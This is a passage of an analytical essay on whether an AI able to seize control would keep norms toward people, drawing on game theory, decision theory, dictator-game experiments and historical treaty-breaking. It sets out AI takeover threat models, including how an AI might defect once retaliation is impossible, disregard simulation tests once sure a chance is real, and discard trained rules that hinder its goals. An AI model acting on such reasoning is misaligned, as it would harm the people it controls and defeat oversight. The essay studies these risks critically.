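Suspicion between copies is a more serious danger. Copies that learn from different experiences may come to want different things, and a copy that thinks another has changed might attack it first, as both sides do in Salib and Goldstein's game. The agent would therefore have to keep checking its copies.

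Palladium doubts that it could, citing mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. But an agent may have very good evidence that its successor will be faithful even if it cannot prove it, just as people run organisations without proof of each other's loyalty.

Good evidence may not be enough over a very long time. If the risk of an irreparable split were one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one split within a thousand years would be about 63%. The essay may be right that singletons eventually fail, though its arguments do not show that they would fail soon. It also predicts that AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence will cause human extinction anyway, so a singleton's eventual failure would be little comfort to people.

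### Does one agent play a repeated game with itself?

Even an agent with no copies has past and future selves. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued that a person's successive selves are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future.

Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0, 60 points due on day 10 are worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and 100 points due on day 12 are worth 100/13, or about 7.7, so the person plans to wait for the 100. But on day 10, the 60 points are worth 60 and the 100 points are worth 100/3, or about 33, so the person takes the 60.

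Ainslie proposes that people resist such temptations by treating each choice as a precedent. Someone who smokes today expects to smoke tomorrow, so one cigarette puts the whole plan of quitting at risk. A personal rule then works like a cooperative norm, with each day's self keeping to it so that later selves will too. This game is unusual because tomorrow's self cannot punish today's, so the rule holds only if today's self cares what happens later.

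A consistent maximiser would not need such rules. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per day, 100 points two days later are always worth 81 points on the earlier day, so the agent prefers them to 60 points on that day. It makes the same choice ten days ahead and on the day itself, so its successive selves have nothing to bargain over. They might have something to bargain over if its goals drifted. An agent that expected to want something else next year could try to bind its later self in advance, but this would be more like restraining a successor than following a shared norm.

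### Would internal norms protect outsiders?

If a dominant AI turned out to be a group of copies with partly separate interests, and the copies developed strict norms of fairness, those norms might cover how to divide computing time and settle disputes but have nothing to do with people. A dictator's small coalition may likewise be fair in sharing among its members what it takes from everyone else. In the tax example, a ruling group with a third of after-tax income could treat its own members as equals while taxing the whole society at 25% for its own benefit.

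Norms within a ruling group have sometimes spread to outsiders. Olson argues that democracy is most likely to emerge when several groups are evenly matched and live too closely together to divide the country between them. After the English civil wars, no faction could defeat all the others, so they accepted a shared parliament, independent courts and a Bill of Rights. The vote spread gradually, as people without it gained leverage because voters profited from dealing with them and because they were hard to suppress. Rival copies of an AI might likewise seek human allies, but only while people had something to offer or could make themselves hard to suppress.

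## Can cooperation be rational in a single encounter?

Rival copies of an AI might develop norms because they would keep meeting. But some philosophers and computer scientists argue that two agents can have a reason to cooperate even if they meet only once and neither can punish the other. If so, an agent that has taken control might still have a reason to show restraint, because that reason would not depend on what anyone could do to it later.

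### Players who reason alike

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who each know the other is rational should be able to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes J. V. Howard's account of the argument, which compares the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum. If the players are equally rational and in the same situation, they will make the same choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they will then get 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 point each if they defect, so cooperating is better.

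Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". In a 1985 passage that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes, he argues that if logic forces one player to defect, it has already forced the others to defect for the same reasons. His argument requires the players to be rational, to count on each other to be rational, and to count on each other to count on it. Hofstadter thought it was enough for players to know that they were similarly able thinkers, a claim Barasz and colleagues call controversial.

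Two players are rarely exact copies, so a match may be only probable. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice as A with probability q, whichever choice A makes. If A cooperates, A expects 3q points, because a mismatch brings nothing. If A defects, A expects q + 5(1 − q). Cooperation is at least as good if

3q ≥ q + 5(1 − q),

which simplifies to q ≥ 5/7, or about 71%. If q is 0.9, A expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. If q is 0.5, A's choice reveals nothing about B's, and A expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

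It isn't enough for A to think that B will probably cooperate. Let a be the probability that B cooperates if A does, and b the probability that B cooperates if A defects. A expects 3a from cooperating and 1 + 4b from defecting, so cooperation is at least as good if

a − b ≥ (1 + b)/3.

B must therefore be at least 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate if A cooperates than if A defects. If B will cooperate whatever A does, the difference is zero and A should defect. A ruler whose subjects have no choice but to cooperate is in A's position.

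### Is a correlation a reason to act?

This calculation has no place in the standard analysis of the game, which uses causal decision theory. Under that theory, an agent should consider only what its choice would cause. A's choice does not cause B's, so defection remains the dominant strategy. Similarly, a high barometer reading goes with good weather, but pushing the needle up does not improve the weather. Under evidential decision theory, by contrast, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and A's cooperation is evidence that B will cooperate too.

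Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace the dispute between these theories to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who pointed it out in 1969. His example was Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Evidential reasoners take only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal reasoners take both, because their choice can't change whether the money is there. But if the predictor fills the closed box regardless of what it expects you to do, evidential reasoners take both boxes too.

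Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and few people ever face a copy of themselves. AI agents might, because many people may use copies of the same agent to act for them. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which one common learning method produced behaviour closer to causal reasoning, and other work in which different methods produced behaviour closer to evidential reasoning. Whether an AI would cooperate with a near-copy may therefore depend on how developers trained it as well as on how intelligent it is.

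These arguments give people little protection. A person deciding whether to trust an AI and an AI deciding whether to take over have different information, ways of thinking and problems to solve, so their choices seem unlikely to be correlated strongly enough. Also, by the time the AI can take over, people may already have built it, connected it to their systems and become less cautious. If the AI knows this, its choice is no longer evidence about theirs, and even an evidential reasoner should defect.

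### Programs that can read each other

Cooperation can also be rational between players who are not similar, if each can see how the other makes decisions. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

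Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to spend. Both value spending on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the funds have no money left for another round. But if AI systems with public code manage both funds, each system's decision can depend on how the other decides.

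The simplest program that sustains cooperation in a single game cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points under the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects, so neither has a reason to switch. A causal decision theorist can accept this result because each player's choice of program causally affects what the other's program does.

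This equilibrium is very fragile. As Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. If each program instead ran the other's code to see what it does, neither would ever finish. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it.

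Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead of simulations. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about formal systems that can describe their own proofs. Suppose such a system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, the statement is true. Under the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. This is surprising, since one would expect to need separate evidence that the proof exists. (A sentence that asserts only that it has a proof turns out, for this reason, to have one.)

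If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each program would find that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, making the statement true. The formal system can prove this conditional from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate. This rules out mutual defection, because each program defects only if it finds no proof that the other cooperates.

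The two programs don't need to share a programming language or even axioms. The result also holds for programs that check proofs only up to some length, as any real computer must, provided the limit is high enough. If its axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes related programs, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's.

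FairBot's one weakness, from a maximiser's point of view, is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 2 more points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. The table shows how many points each program on the left gets against each program along the top.

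| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

To defend exploiting the unconditional cooperator, they imagine someone with a cold. The virus could have mutated to make its host seriously ill but didn't, so in a sense it has cooperated. Nobody would infect their friends to repay it. They admit that the example is facetious and that the case would be different if the virus could predict what its host would do, or if the host cared about viruses. People who would go along with an AI whatever it did are in much the same position as the virus.

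People could try to act more like FairBot and cooperate only with an AI that would cooperate in return. But they can't yet read an AI's motives, so they would have no proof to act on and would have to defect. It doesn't help that the AI might be able to read them. (David Gauthier's argument that it pays to be someone who keeps agreements also depends on others being able to recognise such a person.)

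Barasz and colleagues say that their results do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. The programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations, and the results have no direct implications for humans. Two superintelligences might come closer to these conditions, but they could still disagree about which of many possible bargains to make. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* argues that greater capability does not obviously guarantee a solution, because the problem comes from the other agent and not from a lack of technology.

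### How much an AI's choice must affect people's

People do make one choice that matters a great deal to an AI, which is whether to release it. Suppose a released AI could take everything, which would be worth 100 to it, and an AI that people never release gets nothing. Some AIs would leave people a share f of the total. Let s be the probability that developers release an AI of this kind, and t the probability that they release one that would keep everything. An AI that shares can expect 100(1 − f)s, and one that doesn't can expect 100t. Sharing is therefore at least as good if

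f ≤ 1 − t/s.

If the developers release 90% of AIs that would share and 30% of those that wouldn't, an AI does better on average by sharing, as long as it gives up less than two thirds of everything. If they release half of each kind, giving up anything makes the AI worse off, because its willingness to share doesn't affect its chance of release. This is like a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box whatever the agent will choose.

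Even a favourable ratio gives the AI a reason to share only if it follows the policy that would have been best for it before the developers decided. A causal reasoner should keep everything after its release, since nothing it does can change the developers' decision. An evidential reasoner that knows it is free should do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares have long defended theories that support sharing in such cases, in which an agent considers how others' predictions depend on the way it decides.

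Soares nevertheless denies that such theories would give people a good future. An AI with an advanced decision theory would cooperate when doing so served its goals, not out of fellow feeling for other reasoners. It would have no reason to reward developers who released it because a competitor was close behind or because they had misjudged it. If developers could tell which AIs would share with people, they could probably also build one that treated people well without a bargain.

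Critics reply that this argument is convincing if the AI must give up half the universe, but weaker if it gives up only a tiny share. Under the formula, an AI could rationally give up one part in a million if its intention to share raised its chance of release by about one part in a million, so the developers would need only very slight insight into its motives.

A defender of Soares's position can answer that a superintelligence could study how the developers reached their decision and conclude that its intentions had played no part. To refuse to give up even one star system, perhaps one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within its reach, it would have to be about as sure of this as we can be that 80 tosses of a fair coin won't all come up heads. It is hard to say whether any mind could be that sure about a past decision, but a superintelligence with good records and a star's worth of energy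 to use on the question might be.

Paul Christiano argues that an AI might care about people very slightly, and he could be right even if every bargain failed. However, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* describes his dispute with Soares and Yudkowsky as unresolved. Even an AI that meant to spare a small share of resources might kill a great many people while taking control.

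### Partners that never meet

The universe may be large enough to contain many other civilisations, most too far away ever to exchange a message with Earth. Oesterheld proposed in 2017 that agents in such a universe might still have reason to cooperate. An agent that helps distant strangers achieve their goals gains evidence that strangers who reason as it does are also helping others, including itself. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay from early 2026, discusses this idea as "evidential cooperation in large worlds".

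Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of its own goal to provide 3 units of what a distant agent wants, and the distant agent can do the same. Helping is worthwhile if it raises the other agent's probability of helping by more than one third. The agents don't negotiate, and neither can check what the other has done. According to the essay, the cooperation depends on the correlation between them, so it should be weaker between agents that are less alike. A causal decision theorist would see no reason to help.

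An AI that accepted this argument would have a reason to help agents that reason as it does and have resources of their own. People under its control might meet neither condition. They would benefit only if some of those distant agents cared about them enough to make sacrifices for them.

People who had kept control of their own AI might be willing to share resources with an AI that had other goals. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people keep control and a 99% chance that an AI with other goals takes over. A share x of the universe's resources is worth x to the AI, which values every part equally. It is worth √x to people, who value the first part much more than the rest. If the winner takes everything, the expected value is 0.01 for people and 0.99 for the AI. If instead 0.5% of resources go to people's goals and the rest to the AI's, whoever wins, people can expect about 0.07 and the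 AI 0.995, so both do better.

This would be a bargain between possible worlds, or between distant places where things turned out differently. The winner would have to honour it after learning that it had won. People who had won would have to give up 99.5% of their resources and work out which of many possible goals the AI would have had. The AI would have to be confident that they would hand over those resources.

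The same difficulty arises with any distant benefactor. If it wants there to be happy people, it can probably create them at home with fewer resources than it would have to give an AI elsewhere to spare some. It would have a reason to make the trade if it cared about these people in particular, or if it already had so much that another happy world at home would add little.

### Would a wider community protect the weak?

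Even an agent that nobody on Earth can resist might be a minor power in a larger community. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might include alien civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of simulations, or gods. Bostrom thinks one probably exists, partly because an infinite or immensely large universe would likely contain civilisations far more advanced than ours.

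The host could influence places it can't reach by treating things it controls, and that agents elsewhere care about, well or badly depending on how it expects those agents to behave. Its members might develop common norms because advanced societies tend towards the same values, because they deal with each other directly, or because each adjusts its choices to what it expects of the others. Bostrom concludes that people have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect such norms.

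These norms would help people only if the host wanted the weak to be safe and had enough influence to make exploiting them unprofitable. Suppose a fraction m of an agent's one-shot encounters are with agents that can predict its behaviour and will cooperate with it only if it doesn't exploit the helpless. The rest are with helpless agents that always cooperate. If it exploits the helpless agents, it gets 5 from each of them and 1 from each of the predictors, an average of 5 − 4m. If it never exploits them, it gets 3 from every encounter. Exploitation therefore yields more unless m is at least one half.

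The fraction rises with the amount at stake. If each encounter with the helpless were worth ten times as much as the others, m would have to be at least 10/11, or about 91%. An AI that could take Earth and everything within reach of it would gain an enormous amount by exploiting people, so distant protectors would need to offer a great deal in return. They would also have to care specifically about how the AI treats people. As Barasz and colleagues observe about their programs, an agent can reward or punish another for any feature of its code, and the theory gives no special reason to reward kindness.

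The 2026 essay breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions, each of which depends on those before it. They are that rationality is a useful way to understand such civilisations, that some of them can coordinate, that these also have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole, that some of those preferences give others moral or prudential reasons to act, and that a superintelligence can discover those preferences. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third.

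An advanced civilisation could also have many reasons to take no interest in anyone else's behaviour. It might prefer to hide from possible enemies, think interference wrong, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cool enough for it to compute more efficiently. Messages between civilisations would take so long that even those in contact might have only one real chance to deal with each other. If they think in radically different ways, they might be poor at predicting one another, and their choices might be only weakly correlated.

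The essay also distinguishes norms from domination. In its sense, a norm depends on mutual expectations and on restraint or enforcement that goes both ways, so a rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is not a norm. An AI that spared people out of fear of the host would be obeying a stronger power, as a weak state might. That fear could still protect people, but only while the AI believed the host was watching. Bostrom acknowledges that some prudential reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainties that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have.

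### What if the agent might be in a simulation?

An agent may also restrain itself because it can't tell whether its situation is real. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with a trust game. Player 1 can give player 2 $10, which triples to $30. Player 2 can then return as much as it likes. In a single game, player 2 has no incentive to return anything, so player 1 has no incentive to give.

Now suppose the players are AI agents, and player 1 can simulate player 2 before deciding. When player 2 finds itself with $30, it may be the simulated version, and the real one will get the money only if the simulated one returns enough. Suppose player 2 cares only about real money and expects its real self to return $15 as well. Returning $15 then leaves its real self $15 better off if it is the simulation, but costs it $15 if it is real, so it should return the money if it thinks there is at least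 an even chance that it is the simulation.

Philosophers disagree about what probability player 2 should assign to being a simulation. Suppose that player 1 runs one simulation with a probability of one half and otherwise runs none. Some would say one third, because player 2 might be in any of three equally likely situations. Others would say one quarter, because player 2 learns nothing about whether player 1 ran a simulation from finding itself in the game. With these payoffs, player 2 should keep the money on either view. If player 1 always ran several simulations, player 2 should return the money.

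Developers could use the same method before a takeover. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that regulators might run copies of a trading program in a simulated market and impose real fines if the copies used a harmful strategy. An AI may likewise pass up a chance to seize control if it suspects the chance is a test. But a regulator can collect the fine because it still has power over the program's owner. Once an AI is sure that the opportunity is real and it will succeed, testing gives it no reason to hold back.

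People might instead promise that, if they keep control of AI, they will simulate powerful AIs and reward those that treat the simulated people well. An AI in the real world might then restrain itself in case it was in a simulation. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in one, and that it would lose 1 point by sparing people in reality and nothing by sparing them in a simulation. The reward would have to be at least 99 points for sparing people to be worthwhile. If the AI would lose only 0.0001 points, a reward of about 0.01 would be enough. As with the chance of release, the argument is much stronger for a small concession than for a large one.

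Unlike superrationality and FairBot, this argument doesn't require people to think like the AI or to read its code. But people could reward the AI only in worlds where they had kept control, and only with the resources they had there. A superintelligence might also realise that its surroundings contained far more computing power than any simulation people could run.

The AI would find it harder to rule out simulators with much greater resources, but it would also have little idea what they wanted. They might reward kindness to people, success at the AI's own goal, or something it had never thought of. If the AI thought they were as likely to reward it for sparing people as for taking everything, and by the same amount, the two possibilities would cancel out, leaving it with the reasons it had before.

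## Do people keep to norms when no one can punish them?

Most people who treat a stranger fairly do so without first considering whether the stranger reasons as they do or whether they might be in a simulation. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of travellers who tip in a foreign restaurant they never plan to revisit. The law doesn't require the tip, the waiter is not a relative, and nobody they know is watching. Behaviour like this is the main evidence that norms can outlast the repeated dealings that produced them. How far this evidence applies to a dominant agent depends on why people behave this way, which researchers still dispute.

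### Giving money to someone who has no say

Economists study this behaviour with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The stranger can't refuse or respond, and in the standard version the two play once and never learn who the other is. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it, yet dictators consistently give substantial sums.

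In *Dictator games* (2011), Engel pooled about 25 years of these experiments. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked his analysis in 2014 and found it robust, except for the effect of letting the dictator also take money from the other player. Some experiments, including those of John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008), allowed this. Engel had found that the option made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann coded it differently and found that it substantially reduced giving.

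Giving nothing looks less selfish when the dictator could also take. Suppose the dictator has $10 and the stranger has $5. Keeping the $10 is the meanest choice if the dictator can only give, but it looks moderate if he can also take the stranger's $5. Some of the giving in the standard game may therefore come from a wish to avoid the worst option available. A dominant agent can always take, so the standard game probably overstates how generous such an agent would be, even if it had human motives.

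Giving also depends on who might find out and on how much the dictator knows about the recipient. In experiments by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in the 1990s, a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what, cut giving by about half. In other experiments, telling dictators the recipient's family name raised the average gift from 18% of the money to 27%. The average rose to 52% when dictators could identify the recipient and the recipient could tell them something about himself.

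The double-blind result suggests that much ordinary generosity, though far from all of it, depends on being observed. The remaining half is harder to interpret, because some people may not fully believe that their choice is secret, and all of them go back afterwards to a world where other people can reward and punish them.

### Three explanations

One explanation, called the mismatch hypothesis, is that people's instincts fit a time when one-off meetings were rare. Our ancestors lived in small groups and travelled on foot, so they were likely to see someone they had met again. Instincts that worked well then may now lead people to keep to norms even when no one can punish them, as in a laboratory experiment or a restaurant abroad.

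Another explanation is that people have evolved to be what Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich call strong reciprocators. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* describes strong reciprocity as a tendency to cooperate even when doing so hurts the cooperator and brings no reward now or later. Groups with many generous people may beat groups with few. If groups competed often enough, and the losers died out or copied the winners, generosity could spread even if generous people did worse than selfish people in their own group. Fehr and Henrich argued in 2003 that ethnographic and experimental evidence counted against the mismatch hypothesis, but its supporters were not convinced.

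The third explanation is that people learn norms from those around them and keep following them in the laboratory. Generosity in these games varies widely between societies, which is easier to explain if people learn it. But it is unclear what the variation depends on. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, offers are higher in societies where people buy and sell more in markets, whereas Engel found that people in less developed countries gave more in dictator games.

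The three explanations overlap, and the same results often fit more than one of them. But they have different implications for an agent that has taken control. An instinct might persist because the agent can't help it, while a learned norm might last only as long as the agent has a group to conform to.

### How uncertainty can make generosity pay

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated the mismatch hypothesis in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. Nobody who meets a stranger can be sure that they will never meet again. Being generous to someone you never see again wastes one favour, but cheating someone you do see again may lose you years of cooperation. Evolution should therefore favour people who are often generous to strangers they never see again, because this helps them avoid cheating someone they will meet again.

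In the simulation by Delton and colleagues, each generation had 500 agents, sorted into pairs. Some pairs played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the rest played a repeated game of uncertain length. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner between 1.5 and 10 points, depending on the run. Agents could either play tit for tat or always defect. Before choosing, each agent saw a number that hinted at which game it was in. High numbers were more common in repeated games and low numbers in one-shot games, but the two ranges overlapped, so no number was conclusive.

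In the first set of simulations, agents used the clue to judge, as accurately as possible, which game was more likely. Each agent also inherited a probability of cooperating if it believed the game was one-shot. This probability started close to zero. Agents with more points tended to have more offspring, which inherited the probability with occasional small mutations. Each run lasted 10,000 generations.

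The number usually did not stay near zero. The table gives results for runs in which half of the games were one-shot and the benefit was 3 points.

| Chance that an agent with a one-shot belief was wrong | Average length of repeated games | Cooperation despite a one-shot belief |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it will meet its partner again, and the partner plays tit for tat. In a repeated game of 10 rounds, an agent that cooperates gets 2 points per round, or 20 in total, while one that always defects gets 3 points in the first round and nothing after that. Defecting therefore loses 17 points if the game is repeated, while cooperating loses 1 point if it is one-shot. Cooperating has the higher expected score if the chance of a repeated game is above 1 in 18, or about 6%. An agent that correctly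 puts the chance at 16% is right to cooperate, even though it will probably never meet its partner again.

In the second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the strength of evidence they needed before believing that a game was one-shot could evolve. They evolved to need very strong evidence. With similar settings, they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

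This difference between the two sets matters for an agent that takes control. In the first set, an agent that believes a game is one-shot cooperates with the same probability whether it is 51% or 99.9% sure. In the second, enough evidence that the game is one-shot always leads it to defect. The figures of 60% and 1% imply that agents in the second set stopped cooperating once the chance of another round fell below roughly 8%. Both populations would look generous to an observer, but only the first would stay generous when the game was obviously about to end.

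Delton and colleagues argue that people can never be certain an interaction is one-shot while both parties are alive, because they could meet again until something such as a death rules it out. The agents in their model can't rule out another meeting themselves, but an agent planning a takeover can. It may well still meet the people it rules every day, though, so what matters to it is the chance that they will ever be able to retaliate.

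The losses from the two mistakes would also be different, because an agent that wrongly restrained itself would give up far more than one favour. If it gave up 17 points instead of 1, the chance of retaliation would have to be at least 50% for restraint to be the better choice.

### Does the result depend on how people can respond?

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran the simulation with more strategies. In the original, an agent that defected in the first round had to keep defecting. Zefferman let agents defect once and then start to cooperate. He also added a version of tit for tat that retaliates only after two defections in a row.

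Against a forgiving partner, an agent that defects in the first round and then cooperates gets 3 points in that round instead of 2 and loses nothing later, so defecting against a partner it will meet again is no longer a serious mistake. Across all 750 combinations of settings, the cooperation that Delton and colleagues had found in one-shot games virtually disappeared. Agents learned to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that they would meet again.

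Zefferman concluded that repeated dealings can lead different groups to very different norms, so people do best by learning their own group's norms. If groups then compete, those with more cooperative norms tend to win.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, replied that these results agree with their model. They describe a tired traveller at an airport who refuses to share a cab with a stranger, then finds at a job interview the next day that the stranger chairs the department. The refusal hurt the traveller only because sharing the cab would have been a good way to start a long relationship. If the best opening move is to defect even when you know the relationship will last, you lose nothing by mistaking it for a short one. The original model had assumed that cooperation is beneficial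 in long relationships, and it produced no one-shot generosity when that assumption was false.

The reply is correct about the logic but narrows the claim. Uncertainty can extend cooperation from long relationships to brief ones, but it can't explain why people cooperate in long relationships to begin with.

In a further criticism, Zimmermann and Efferson find that the behaviour that evolves in models of this kind matches what an unbiased rational agent would do, so it requires no lasting bias towards generosity. This weakens the case that the same process would restrain a dominant agent. If generosity is rational only because one might meet someone again, a rational agent will stop being generous when another meeting becomes unlikely enough.

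### Generous to whom?

Competition between groups may have contributed more to human generosity than the Delton model allows. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) compared repeated interaction, group competition and the two together in a large set of evolutionary models. In the game the agents played, one player could pass some money to another, who could then pass some back, and each transfer doubled in value.

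Repeated dealings alone did not sustain cooperation when strategies were flexible enough. Cooperative strategies spread at first. But once everyone was generous, it hardly mattered how an agent would have responded to a mean partner, so those responses drifted. This allowed the spread of strategies that gave more than a mean partner had given but less than a generous one had. These then lost out to strategies that always gave back a little less than they had received. Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

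Group competition alone supported cooperation only in a narrow range of conditions, partly because the groups soon became very similar. The two mechanisms together worked much better. Agents evolved to increase cooperation with members of their own group and let it decline with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues also ran a one-shot version of the game with people in Papua New Guinea, who behaved the same way.

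*What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* gives a different explanation, citing evidence that people favour their own group because they expect its members to return favours. If a dominant agent's generosity had evolved through group competition, it might treat the people living under it as outsiders. If its generosity depended on expecting favours in return, those people might have none to offer.

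### What powerful states have done

The dictator in a laboratory game controls a few dollars for a few minutes. In some historical cases, one side had much more power over another and held it for much longer.

One example is the broken treaties that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in their last-round argument. European powers made treaties with Native American nations that could still resist, then drove those nations off the treaty land once they were too weak to. Breaking the treaties must have hurt the Europeans' reputation somewhat, but evidently not enough to stop them. They already had a poor reputation in diplomacy, and their sense of honour may not have extended to people they regarded as foreign. The East India Company did something similar in eighteenth-century Bengal. It made a deal to help the military commander Mir Jafar become the region's ruler, and soon ruled Bengal itself.

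Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge counterexamples. Some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and some of the nations they dealt with survive today. Many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. So the shift in power made betrayal possible but not certain, and the outcome depended on who held the power and whom they thought they owed anything.

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best-known case of a strong state making large sacrifices for people who could do nothing for it in return. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, and for decades afterwards the navy tried to stop other countries' ships from carrying slaves. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) treats this sixty-year campaign as a rare exception, because states often support moral causes that demand little of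 them, such as disaster relief, but almost never ones that require them to give up many lives, much of their income or their security. The United States, for instance, withdrew from Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes how Britain's patrols against the slave trade required many ships and men and a lot of money, but brought Britain no direct economic benefit. The navy kept ships off West Africa even while Britain was fighting the Napoleonic Wars, the Opium Wars and the Crimean War. Some politicians tried to end the patrols because of the expense. Gwee and Tan studied the votes on these attempts and found that supporters of the patrols were motivated mainly by principled opposition to the slave trade, not self-interest.

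This is good evidence that people will pay to uphold a norm on behalf of strangers who can neither reward nor punish them, but weaker evidence that the norm needed no enforcement. The abolitionists had campaigned for twenty years before the 1807 ban, and when Parliament voted to keep the patrols going, supporters and opponents had to answer each other in public. British campaigners therefore had some power over the government, even though the enslaved people had none. Historians also still disagree about the motives for the original ban.

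Britain faced constraints abroad, too. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes decades of negotiation that produced one of the first international treaty regimes, covering Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and Africa. Britain relied on treaties to search and seize foreign ships, so it had reason to care what other governments thought of it. It also fought the Opium Wars while it was suppressing the slave trade, so its costly commitment to one group of strangers did not extend to everyone it could overpower.

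Neither case shows what a truly dominant agent would do, because the states that broke treaties and the state that fought the slave trade all had rivals abroad, critics at home, and leaders who knew that others would succeed them. The treaty cases are still worrying because these constraints didn't stop those states from breaking their word. If a power with rivals will betray people too weak to resist it, having no rivals is unlikely to make it more faithful. Without these constraints, a British ruler who sincerely opposed slavery could have ended the trade more quickly, but one who didn't care about it could have ignored the abolitionists.

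### Would the same thing happen in another kind of mind?

Yudkowsky and Soares trace human honour partly to the crudeness of natural selection. The benefits of a good reputation come only much later, so natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of lying and cheating than a habit of keeping one's word only when it was useful. As a result, people sometimes keep promises that bring them no benefit, and a few have chosen death over dishonour.

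Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a system's internal numbers to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process will produce the same shortcut. Even if training did produce some lasting preference about promises, they expect a superintelligence to satisfy it in a strange way that does people no good, much as people's appetite for ice cream no longer serves the purpose their tastes evolved for.

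They have good reason to doubt that an AI would acquire an exact copy of human honour, but a motive could differ from the human one in many ways and still survive a takeover. Delton and colleagues' two populations suggest two possibilities. An AI might have learned to treat people well unless it had strong evidence that they could never retaliate, in which case its norm would fail when people needed it. Or it might have learned to treat people well regardless of their power. Training based only on behaviour while people were still in control might not favour one over the other.

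A crude rule may also not last in a mind that can examine and change itself. People can't easily edit the motives evolution gave them, but an AI that followed a rule only because training had never corrected it might notice that the rule hindered its other goals and remove it. An AI that cared about the people the rule protected would have no reason to remove it. Someone who learns that kindness to strangers may have evolved because strangers might meet again can still be glad to be kind, because they don't value the motive for its origin.

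On Bicchieri's account, social norms depend on people's expectations. A norm that an AI had learned from people might depend on their expectations too. If so, the AI would lose that reason to follow it once it stopped caring what they expected.

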